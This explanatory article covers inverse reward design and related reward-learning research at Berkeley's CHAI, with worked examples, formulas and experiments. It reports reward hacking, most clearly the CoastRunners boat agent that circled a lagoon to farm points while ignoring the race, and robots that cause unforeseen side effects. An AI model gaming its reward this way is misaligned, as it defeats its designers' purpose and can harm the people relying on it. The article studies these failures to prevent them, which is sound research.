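# Inverse Reward Design and Reward Learning at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

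## What problem was this research trying to solve, and what did it start from?

Inverse reward design is a method that uses the reward function a person wrote to infer what that person wanted. A reward function is a rule that scores states or courses of action. Engineers use one to set the goal of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as high a total score as it can. The method belongs to a line of work on reward learning that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, began publishing in 2016. They started from a practical problem with writing rewards by hand. People choose scores that make sense in the situations they have in mind, but the same rule also scores situations they never considered, and the agent pursues those scores just as hard.

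### A boat race and a vase

In a much-cited case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it steered in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

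The learning algorithm worked as intended here, and the problem was the points. DeepMind (2020) described them as a shaping reward, a bonus given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such bonuses can change which course of action is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the gains and losses around any closed loop cancel out. The points from the targets in the lagoon did not cancel out this way.

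A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagined a woman, Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door walks straight through the vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had used a similar vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to illustrate what they called a negative side effect. They explained that a penalty for breaking vases is not enough, because the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to list every possible disruption. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major damage for a tiny gain on its task. The 2016 paper reserved the term reward hacking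 for cases like the boat, where an easy trick scores well and defeats the designer's purpose.

One remedy is to penalise all change, which requires no knowledge of what people want. Amodei and colleagues considered the simplest version, a penalty that grows with the distance between the present state and the starting state. A robot with that penalty would also resist changes it didn't cause, including natural changes and those made by other people. Comparing the present state with the one that would exist if the robot had stood still fixes this, but standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Shah and colleagues raised the more basic objection that people want some side effects, and a general penalty discourages those too. The robot needs information about people to tell which changes they want.

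### The group at Berkeley

CHAI's reward-learning work tried to get that information. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, launched the center in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the launch and listed value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning first among the likely research topics. CHAI describes itself as a multi-institution research group whose goal is to steer AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". At the launch, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", and that robots should observe people and learn from them (Popular Science, *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn*). Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, both Berkeley professors, joined him at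 the start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author of the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design. Smitha Milli co-wrote the second of these and a later paper on human feedback in general, and Rohin Shah led the work on what a robot can learn from the state of the world. CHAI (2017) announced the inverse reward design paper as joint work with OpenAI, where Abbeel also had a post.

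### Tasks, features and weights

The Berkeley papers use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a time horizon that fixes the number of steps. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

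Scoring each state separately is hopeless in any but the smallest world, so many of these methods score features instead. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as "is grass" or "number of broken vases". The reward for a trajectory is then a weighted sum,

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where ξ is the trajectory, each φ is the total of one feature along it, and each w is the weight on that feature. Suppose Alice gives 10 points for reaching the purple door and takes off 1 point per step. The straight route through the vase takes four steps and scores 6, while the detour takes six steps and scores 4. An agent that maximises this reward breaks the vase. If a broken vase costs Alice the equivalent of 20 points, the straight route is really worth −14 to her and the detour is still worth 4. Leaving the vase out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

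The reward Alice wrote is the proxy reward, and the reward that captures what she wants is the true reward, which the agent does not observe. Misspecification is a mismatch between the two. (The word also covers a mismatch between a model of the human and the human.) Better learning does not fix misspecification, since a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data, as Amodei and colleagues noted. The MDP does not help either. It defines the best behaviour for a given reward, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues observed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that it does not explain where the reward comes from.

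The whole literature assumes that a person has a "true reward", a single scoring rule that captures their wishes and stays fixed while the robot learns about it. Economists study a similar problem, in which employers reward employees for the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that employees have desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI arises entirely because the designer knows something that the machine does not. They reasoned that a designer who could write down the correct reward could simply program it in. This presupposes that an agent ends up pursuing whatever reward its designers supply. If it does, the whole problem is to infer the correct reward.

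### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers could already do part of that inference with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Russell had helped define the problem years before CHAI existed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and suggested using it both to copy skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

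In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), many rewards fit the same behaviour. If Alice walks round a vase, she may care about vases, or she may like the feel of the carpet on the longer route. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every course of action equally good. Researchers had therefore either used a rule of thumb to pick one reward or settled for good behaviour without the right reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) took the second approach. Its algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward. That is enough for a robot that repeats a task under the same conditions, but much less reassuring when conditions change, because two rewards that favour the same behaviour in one room can favour different behaviour in another.

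People also make mistakes, and a method that assumes perfect behaviour has no sensible way to handle a slip. The usual repair is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are likelier but not certain. For a choice between options A and B, the model gives

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

and for more options the bottom line has one term for each. The number β (beta) is the rationality coefficient. Let A be worth one unit of reward more than B. At β = 1 the person picks A with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73 percent. At β = 3 the figure is 20.1/21.1, about 95 percent. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the better option. Only the difference in reward counts, multiplied by β, so a person with β = 1 who faces a gap of three units behaves exactly like one with β = 3 who faces a gap of one.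 Choices alone cannot separate a careless person with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences.

Psychologists and economists had long used this formula to model human choice, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derived it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They assumed only that a person settles for good enough, so that on average her choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Among the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in the least further information. The larger the shortfall, the smaller the β. The derivation shows that the formula is a modest assumption given the premise, but not that real people err in this way, with random slips that grow rarer as the stakes rise.

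Given a model of how rewards lead to choices, a robot can use Bayes' rule to infer rewards from choices. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward before the robot sees any evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had applied this method to demonstrations in 2007, so that the answer to an IRL problem became a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

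Suppose the robot in the vase example considers two candidate rewards equally likely. Under one, the detour is worth a unit more to Alice than the straight route, and under the other it is worth a unit less. Alice takes the detour. If the robot assumes β = 1, its probability for the reward that spares the vase rises from 50 to 73 percent, and a second detour raises it to 88 percent. If it assumes β = 3, one detour raises it to 95 percent. How quickly the robot becomes confident depends heavily on β, which its designers usually have to assume. Suppose the robot also considers a third candidate, under which Alice does not care which route she takes, and starts all three at one third. After a single detour, the third candidate stays at exactly one third whatever the value of β, and only the probabilities of the other two change. One detour is therefore evidence of which route Alice would prefer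 if she had a preference, but not of whether she has one.

### One hidden objective, many kinds of evidence

In standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot watches while the human does the task. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced this setup with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore benefits from learning about the reward, and the human benefits from teaching the robot. The shared reward also avoids a problem in standard IRL, where a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to want coffee for itself. Berkeley researchers later called this setting assistance games, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) still lists it first among the center's areas of work.

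The papers that followed share the idea that a person's objective is hidden from the robot, and that anything the robot can see of what the person has done is evidence about it. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this to the written reward itself, which they called merely an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in the context for which it was written. A designer who had tested her robot only in rooms without vases would have written the same reward whether or not she cared about vases, so the lack of a penalty for breaking them is no evidence that she doesn't care. Shah and colleagues applied the idea to the state of the world. If people have used a room for some time and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact, they have probably been taking care to walk round it. Shah's Berkeley dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the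 State of the World*, argued that this kind of evidence is most informative about what should stay as it is, which is also what people are most likely to forget to specify. Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to human behaviour in general, including pushing a robot away or switching it off, and treated each act as a choice from a set of options.

In practice, this lets the robot consider several candidate rewards at once, acting where they agree and taking the cautious course or asking where they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stressed in 2017 that uncertainty alone is not enough for this. The robot has to be uncertain about the matters that the evidence leaves open, because a robot that is equally unsure about everything has no reason to be more careful with the vase than with the carpet.

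The drawback is that each kind of evidence needs its own model of how the person produced it. To learn from an intact vase, a robot has to know what would have happened to the vase if nobody had taken care. Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knows how the world works and has hand-coded features to describe it, and they called these assumptions unrealistic. Jeon and colleagues pointed to a similar weakness in learning from demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to do a task never lists the alternatives she passed over, so the robot's designers have to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

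## How does inverse reward design infer what a designer meant?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained inverse reward design (IRD) with the example of an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to navigate to a target. Alice expects the robot to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a detector to tell them apart and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. The detector was not trained on lava and classifies it arbitrarily, so the reward for driving over it is also arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it. In an earlier abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example of a car that drives too fast on snow because its designer had only clean roads in mind.

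Alice never tested her reward on lava, so she had no reason to correct how it treats lava, much like the designer who tested her robot only in rooms without vases. IRD accounts for this by computing a posterior over possible true rewards that is narrow for the parts of the reward her tests exercised and wide for the rest.

### The design problem and its inverse

Inverse reward design starts from the reward design problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formalised in 2010. In this problem, a designer must write a proxy reward that makes a robot behave in a way that scores well on the true reward. The problem consists of the true reward, the set of proxies she could write, a model of how the robot will behave under each proxy, and a world model. The world model is an MDP without its reward function, and it represents the environment where she expects the robot to work. Singh, Lewis and Barto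 focused on agents of limited ability, which may do better with a reward that differs from the designer's real goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the designer as limited, so her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

In the inverse problem, the robot is given the world model, the set of proxies, the behaviour model and the proxy the designer wrote, and must infer the true reward. It assumes that the better the behaviour a proxy produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. This assumption covers only the training environment, so rewards that would have led the robot along the same paths in Alice's tests count as equally good guesses at what she wants.

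On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell illustrated the training environment with a company that makes household robots. The company might fill a warehouse with mock homes, to cover the range of places its robots will enter, and hire roboticists to adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. IRD addresses how uncertain a robot should be about that reward when it leaves the warehouse. Hadfield-Menell also explained why he would still use written rewards even though the robot should not take them literally. Artificial intelligence researchers settled on reward functions as a way to communicate goals, which he took as a sign that these functions carry a lot of information about what their designers want.

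### From a written reward to a posterior

Write v for the weights in the designer's proxy and w for a candidate set of true weights. Let F(v) be the average feature totals of the routes the robot takes in the training environment when it pursues v. (The designer expects a nearly optimal robot, which picks routes with probability proportional to the exponential of their proxy reward.) If w is the true reward, that behaviour is worth the weighted sum w·F(v). The designer is Boltzmann-rational in her choice of proxy:

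P(v | w) = exp(β · w·F(v)) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the normalising constant, which adds up the top line over every proxy she could have written so that the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, up to a final rescaling:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·F(v)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior.

Suppose Alice's test map has two routes to the target, one along a dirt path and a shorter one across the grass, and she can write one of two proxy rewards, one for each route. She writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. The robot starts with two equally likely candidates for the true reward. In one, grass is bad and the dirt route is one unit better than the grass route. In the other, grass is fine and the dirt route is one unit worse because it is longer. With β = 2, a designer who dislikes grass writes the dirt proxy with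 probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and a designer who doesn't mind grass writes it with probability 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12. The robot's belief that grass is bad therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

No route on the test map touches lava, however, so the lava total in F(v) is zero for every proxy Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero in both the top line and Z(w), and drops out. If the robot began with −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely weights for lava, they remain equally likely afterward, whatever weight Alice's proxy gives lava.

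Without Z(w), the robot would favour rewards that give every route a high score. Suppose a third candidate penalises grass just as much but adds five points to every route. Without the extra points, the dirt route scores 1 and the grass route 0. With them, the routes score 6 and 5. The numerator rises from e² to e¹², about 22,000 times larger, but Z(w) rises by the same factor, so the two candidates come out equal. They should, because a designer with either reward would make the same choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that adding a constant to any feature throughout the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged.

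### Reading a reward the way people read remarks

Linguists study a similar inference in pragmatics, where a listener interprets a remark by considering what the speaker could have said instead. The sentence "some of the apples are red" is true even when all of them are, but listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all would have said "all".

Recent models of this inference use two levels of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a speaker can say only "some" or "all", and a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that all the apples are red or that only some are. A literal listener stays at 50 percent after hearing "some" and becomes certain that all are red after hearing "all". The speaker picks each remark in proportion to the probability this literal listener would then give to the truth. If all the apples are red, she says "some" one time in three. If only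 some are, she always says it. A listener who hears "some" and reasons about her choice therefore gives a 75 percent probability to only some being red.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described IRD as the same kind of interpretation applied to rewards, with the designer in the speaker's place. A robot that optimises the proxy as written corresponds to the literal listener, and Z(w) accounts for the proxies that the designer could have written but didn't. The comparison also shows when a missing penalty is informative. If Alice had not penalised grass, that would have told the robot something about her intentions, because grass was on her map and a penalty would have changed what the robot did. The missing penalty for lava is uninformative because lava was not on her map.

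### Two ways round the normalising constant

Statisticians often avoid computing the normaliser of a posterior by comparing candidates two at a time, so that the factors they share cancel. Z(w) does not cancel, because it differs from one candidate to the next. Problems like this are called doubly intractable, because the posterior and the likelihood inside it each have a constant that nobody can compute. In IRD each term of the inner constant also takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to solve a planning problem in the training environment to find F(u) for a single possible proxy u. The integral in Z(w) runs over the proxies the designer might have written. One referee of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first thought it ran over true rewards, and revised the score after the authors explained.

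The simpler of the two approximations is to draw a sample of N proxies, u₁ to u_N, plan with each one, and add up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate w to the sample as though it were a proxy too:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β · w·F(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β · w·F(uᵢ))

The first term differs between versions of the paper. One version of the preprint has just w·F(w), without the exponential, and the conference proceedings version has the exponential but no β. Only the form above is consistent, since the first term has to be the same kind of quantity as the others.

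Without the extra term, the estimated likelihood can exceed one. Suppose that under some candidate w the behaviour from Alice's proxy is worth 1 unit, while two randomly drawn proxies produce behaviour worth −3 and −4. With β = 2, the likelihood comes out at e²/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 2,600. The candidate gets far too much credit because the sample happened to contain only bad proxies. The extra term adds the behaviour that comes from optimising w itself to the denominator. No behaviour is worth more under w, so the ratio stays at or below one. Including the term means the robot must solve one more planning problem for every candidate it considers.

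The other approximation replaces the proxies with routes. Instead of comparing the robot's behaviour with what other proxies would have produced, it compares that behaviour with every route that is possible in the training environment:

Z(w) = (Σ_ξ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot solves the training environment with Alice's proxy, notes the average feature totals of the resulting routes, and infers a reward as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with exactly those totals. The more skilled it assumes she is at reward design, the larger β is. In the grass example, the robot pretends to have two demonstrations of the dirt route, each with probability 0.73 if grass is bad and 0.27 if grass is fine. Squaring and rescaling those figures gives the same posterior as before, a 0.88 probability that grass is bad. Hadfield-Menell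 and colleagues did not find it surprising that demonstrations could replace the reward. They saw a proxy reward as merely a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment, so demonstrations of that behaviour should carry much the same information.

### Why planning on the average crosses the lava

Once the robot has a posterior over candidate rewards, the standard way to choose a route is to maximise the expected reward. When the rewards are weighted sums, this is equivalent to averaging the weights and planning as if the averages were certain, so the robot picks a route without accounting for its uncertainty about them.

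In the lava example, the possible weights of −10, 0 and +10 average to zero. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava, and the extra steps in the detour around it lower the reward by 0.4. Using the average weights, the crossing is worth 0 and the detour −0.4, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that, in practice, maximising expected utility would do little that optimising the literal proxy doesn't. He also pointed out that driving into the lava isn't a mistake given what the robot knows, since the strange terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold.

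Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning instead. The robot draws a set of weights from its posterior, scores each route under every one of them, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. The crossing's lowest score is −10, while the detour scores −0.4 under all three possible weights, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot draws only three weights from this posterior, there is a 30 percent chance that none of them is −10 and it crosses. With ten draws, the chance is below 2 percent. Researchers later tried the same worst-case rule on groups of reward models for language models.

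The choice between the two rules matters less than it seems to, because the average weight depends heavily on the prior. If the robot initially thinks −10 is more likely than +10 by more than four percentage points, the average falls below −0.4 and the expected-reward planner also takes the detour. A designer who believes that surprises on a robot's route are more often harmful than helpful could put that belief into the prior and keep using expected reward. With worst-case planning, she doesn't have to state that belief. A referee asked what to do about the prior in general, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that IRD cannot work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward.

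### What to do when unsure

Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to a candidate reward doesn't change its probability, so the constant drifts during sampling. This doesn't matter when maximising an average, at least with enough samples, but a worst-case planner tends to select the reward whose constant happened to drift lowest, regardless of what that reward implies about lava.

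The worst-case planner's choice can depend on which option is scored as zero. Consider two actions and two candidate rewards. Under reward A, the first action scores 5 and the second scores 1. Under reward B, they score 2 and 3. The lowest scores are 2 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the planner chooses the first. If every score is instead measured relative to the second action, the scores become 4 and 0 under A, and −1 and 0 under B. Each reward still prefers the same action, but the lowest scores are now −1 and 0, so the planner chooses the second. In general, the planner chooses the option scored as zero unless another option beats it under every reward in the sample.

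The planner therefore needs a reference point, an outcome given the same score under every candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options. If the reference is the initial state, a robot that is very uncertain about the reward stays where it is, or tries to. If the reference is the average feature totals from the training environment, the robot falls back on routes that resemble those it took in training. The third option scores each route under each candidate reward by its log probability for a near-optimal planner with that reward, so the robot looks for routes that compare well with the available alternatives whichever candidate is right.

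The inference cannot choose what a robot should do when it is uncertain, so someone has to specify that fallback. Hadfield-Menell described the reference point as the part of the mathematics where designers do this. He was responding to the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, who had contrasted Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what he types, with Google, which guesses what he means. Filan found Emacs much easier to predict and thought predictability mattered in high-impact systems. Hadfield-Menell replied that, for artificial intelligence in complex settings, predictable often means predictably bad. His answer makes the fallback the part that needs to be predictable, and a designer can inspect it in advance. But the designer may choose badly. Staying put, for example, is a poor fallback for a car on a motorway.

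The planner can find the single worst reward for a whole route, or it can find the worst reward separately at each step and add up the results. The second method is more pessimistic, since the worst reward can change from one square to the next, but it depends less on which rewards are sampled. Suppose a route crosses lava and then a swamp, neither of which appeared in training, and the robot has sampled just two sets of weights. In one, lava is −10 and swamp is +10, and in the other the values are reversed. Each set gives the whole route a total of zero, so the worst case is zero and the route looks harmless. Step by step, the worst case is −10 for the lava and −10 for the swamp. The whole-route method would give the same result only if the sample included a reward that penalised both.

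### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design (IRD) in a small grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves up, down, left or right over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. They generated maps in which neighbouring squares tend to be alike. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with two IRD robots, one for each approximation of the constant, and measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava.

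The first two conditions were proofs of concept, in which the robot could identify terrain directly. In the side-effect condition, the robot had a feature for each of the four terrain types, including lava, and the proxy gave lava an arbitrary weight. In the reward-hacking condition, it had two sensors, each with readings for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. Training evidence can therefore settle how much a target is worth in total, but not how to divide that worth between the sensors. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. If the true reward depends on the sensor that reads lava as a target, a lava square is worth 1, and if it depends on the other sensor, the square is worth −0.2. The worst-case planner heads for a real target, which is worth 1 either way because both sensors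 agree on it.

Both conditions are artificial, since a designer who has built a lava feature has already thought of lava. In the other two conditions the terrain was hidden, and the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the square's terrain. The intended values were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and lava had no assigned value. In the raw-observation version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to those values. In the classifier version, they trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target and applied the values to the labels.

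The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported the rates only as bars on a chart, with a scale that runs to 0.4 for the two proofs of concept and 0.8 for the two hidden-terrain conditions. They wrote that the IRD robots reliably avoided both problems when the features were simple indicators of terrain, and that the raw-observation results essentially matched. The raw-observation success is more striking because those robots had no lava feature to be uncertain about. The three known terrains constrain the weights on the 50 numbers only where those terrains differ from one another. Lava also differs from them in other ways, so many rewards that agree with Alice's on dirt, grass and target score lava badly.

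All the robots did much worse with the classifier. It has only three labels, so it must give one of them to every lava square, and a single square labelled as a target is enough to attract the literal robot. If the classifier guessed at random on a map with ten lava squares, it would label at least one as a target 98% of the time. The IRD robots did worse because their inference also used the classified terrain. The classifier discards the differences between lava and everything else before planning begins, which leaves the planner less uncertainty about lava to act on.

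The experiment has several limitations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner beforehand by comparing the options on the side-effect and reward-hacking worlds, which are two of the four conditions in the main results. Taking the minimum at each step made the biggest difference, and the training feature totals were the best reference point. They attributed the second result to the similarity between training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like the old ones, and expected the best reference point to vary with the situation. They scored the robot only on lava, so one that never moved would have had a perfect score. They also did not compare IRD with a simpler program that detects unfamiliar squares and steers round them, which would have little trouble in at least the side-effect world.

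The biggest gap in the experiments is that they never tested the assumption that people write rewards that work well in the environments where they test them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxies at random in the proofs of concept and set the values themselves in the hidden-terrain conditions, so no one wrote a reward after looking at a training map. One referee recommended accepting the paper but called its worlds toys, and wanted to see the method tried on a real task with a reward written by a person.

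### Where the protection runs out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot that plans for the worst case steers round an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be the key to doing better. In the lava example, suppose the robot can ask Alice before it sets off, and she always answers correctly. The unknown square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. If it is worth −10, she tells the robot to go round, and it loses 0.4. Otherwise the robot crosses and gains 0 or 10. Its average reward is 3.2, compared with 0 for crossing without asking and −0.4 for always taking the detour. Even a robot that maximises expected reward should therefore ask if asking reduces its reward by less than 3.2.

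This matches a more general result in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a dissertation that treats IRD as part of a theory of oversight. In its model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose its action to a person who may veto it. If the person judges correctly, a robot that maximises the person's expected reward always does at least as well by proposing, and does strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing from the veto. The uncertainty that IRD provides therefore gives the robot a reason to ask, and averaging over the posterior discards that uncertainty only when the robot cannot learn more before it acts.

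The inference also takes a lot of computation, because each step requires the robot to solve a planning problem. This is easy on a small grid but becomes the bottleneck in larger worlds. The rewards must also be weighted sums of features, and the choice of features can rule out the right reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a Lavaland robot that sees only the red, green and blue values of each square. In their pictures of the grid, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. Any weighted sum that penalises both red and green must penalise yellow more than either. No candidate reward then matches what Alice wants, so inference over the candidates can only settle on a wrong one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) kept the same model of the designer and adapted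 it to other settings. In the first, the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments.

That model has the most serious weakness. It treats the designer's errors as random slips that become rarer as they lose more reward in the training environment, but a designer can also overlook something in front of her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and studies with human subjects to future work. In the vase example, the straight route was worth −14 and the detour 4 to an Alice who cares about vases, while an Alice who doesn't care scored them at 6 and 4. Suppose her test room did contain a vase, the robot broke it while she was watching the clock, and she kept her reward unchanged. With β = 1 and even priors, IRD puts the probability that she cares about vases at about two in a hundred million, because it assumes that she noticed and approved what happened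 in the test. If the room had contained no vase, the probability would have stayed at one half, because IRD is cautious about what she never tested.

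## Did inverse reward design get beyond small grid worlds?

Inverse reward design (IRD) got beyond small grid worlds, but only into other simulations. Between 2018 and 2021, Berkeley researchers applied it to a simulated robot arm, a flight-booking problem and a simplified driving task. For the arm and the car, they also asked people to write the rewards, which nobody had done in the Lavaland grid world. Since then the method has had little practical use, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because researchers took up other ways to find a good reward.

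### One reward for each environment

A designer usually writes a single reward that has to work in every environment she tests. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, described what tends to happen: a change that corrects the robot in one environment breaks its behaviour in another, and the designer starts tuning again. They let her write a separate reward for each environment and used IRD to combine them. They assumed that she writes each reward with only that environment in mind, so the likelihoods multiply:

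P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) · P(v₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(v_N | w, M_N)

Here vᵢ is the reward she wrote for environment Mᵢ, and each factor after the prior is the IRD likelihood for that environment.

Averaging the weights gives bad answers, though it would be simpler. Suppose Alice's first room contains a vase and no people. She writes −20 for hitting the vase and leaves the weight on people at 0. Her second room contains a person and no vase, so she writes −30 for hitting the person and leaves the vase at 0. The averages are −10 and −15, half of what she meant, because they include two zeros she never thought about. Those zeros don't affect the IRD likelihood, because a weight on something absent from a room doesn't change what the robot does there. It also doesn't matter if she used larger numbers in one room than in the other, since multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best route unchanged.

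Ratner and colleagues tested this on 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person moved sliders to set the weights for a robot on grid maps with five kinds of terrain, once with a separate reward for each of five maps and once with a single reward for all five. Another 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Ratner and colleagues then measured regret, the amount of true reward a robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments the participants had not seen.

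Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing a single reward and led to 69.8 percent less regret. People also found it easier, and in the grid study the average rating for ease and speed rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Some of the reduction in regret might have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards. In the grid study this lowered their regret, but separate rewards still did better.

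That is some of the only evidence that IRD's inference helps with rewards people have written. However, participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, which came from a hidden true reward, so they never had to decide what they wanted. The new grid maps rearranged the same terrains and added nothing like lava, and the robot planned with the average weights instead of preparing for the worst case. The study showed that IRD can save a designer work, but it did not test whether IRD protects against things she failed to foresee.

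The advantage also depends on how the problem is divided into maps. In follow-up grid studies, designed partly to find where the method stops helping, designing a separate reward for each map reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent on average. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains, designing rewards is easy either separately or together, and with all five, each map is nearly as hard as the full problem. The reduction in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

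### Letting the program choose the questions

A reward that works in an environment shows which behaviour the designer likes best there, but not how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to ask her. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight instead of the $7 nonstop she would prefer. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the nonstop, and she considers the job done without having thought about overnight legs.

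IRD can learn from her final reward that the $7 flight suits her best, but not whether she would rather have a cheap red-eye or a more expensive daytime flight. The program therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one that would buy the $6 red-eye and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but when she picks the daytime one, the program learns that she dislikes red-eyes enough to pay more to avoid them. Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single best choice. If four rewards lead to four different behaviours, a designer who never errs can give only four answers to "which is best?", but a series of comparisons can reveal any of 24 rankings.

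The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. Without the subtraction, it would favor questions whose options Alice likes equally, where her answer is random and carries no information. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which Alice sets the weights on one to three features while the program fixes the rest. These are easier to answer than a comparison between two rewards that differ in twenty ways.

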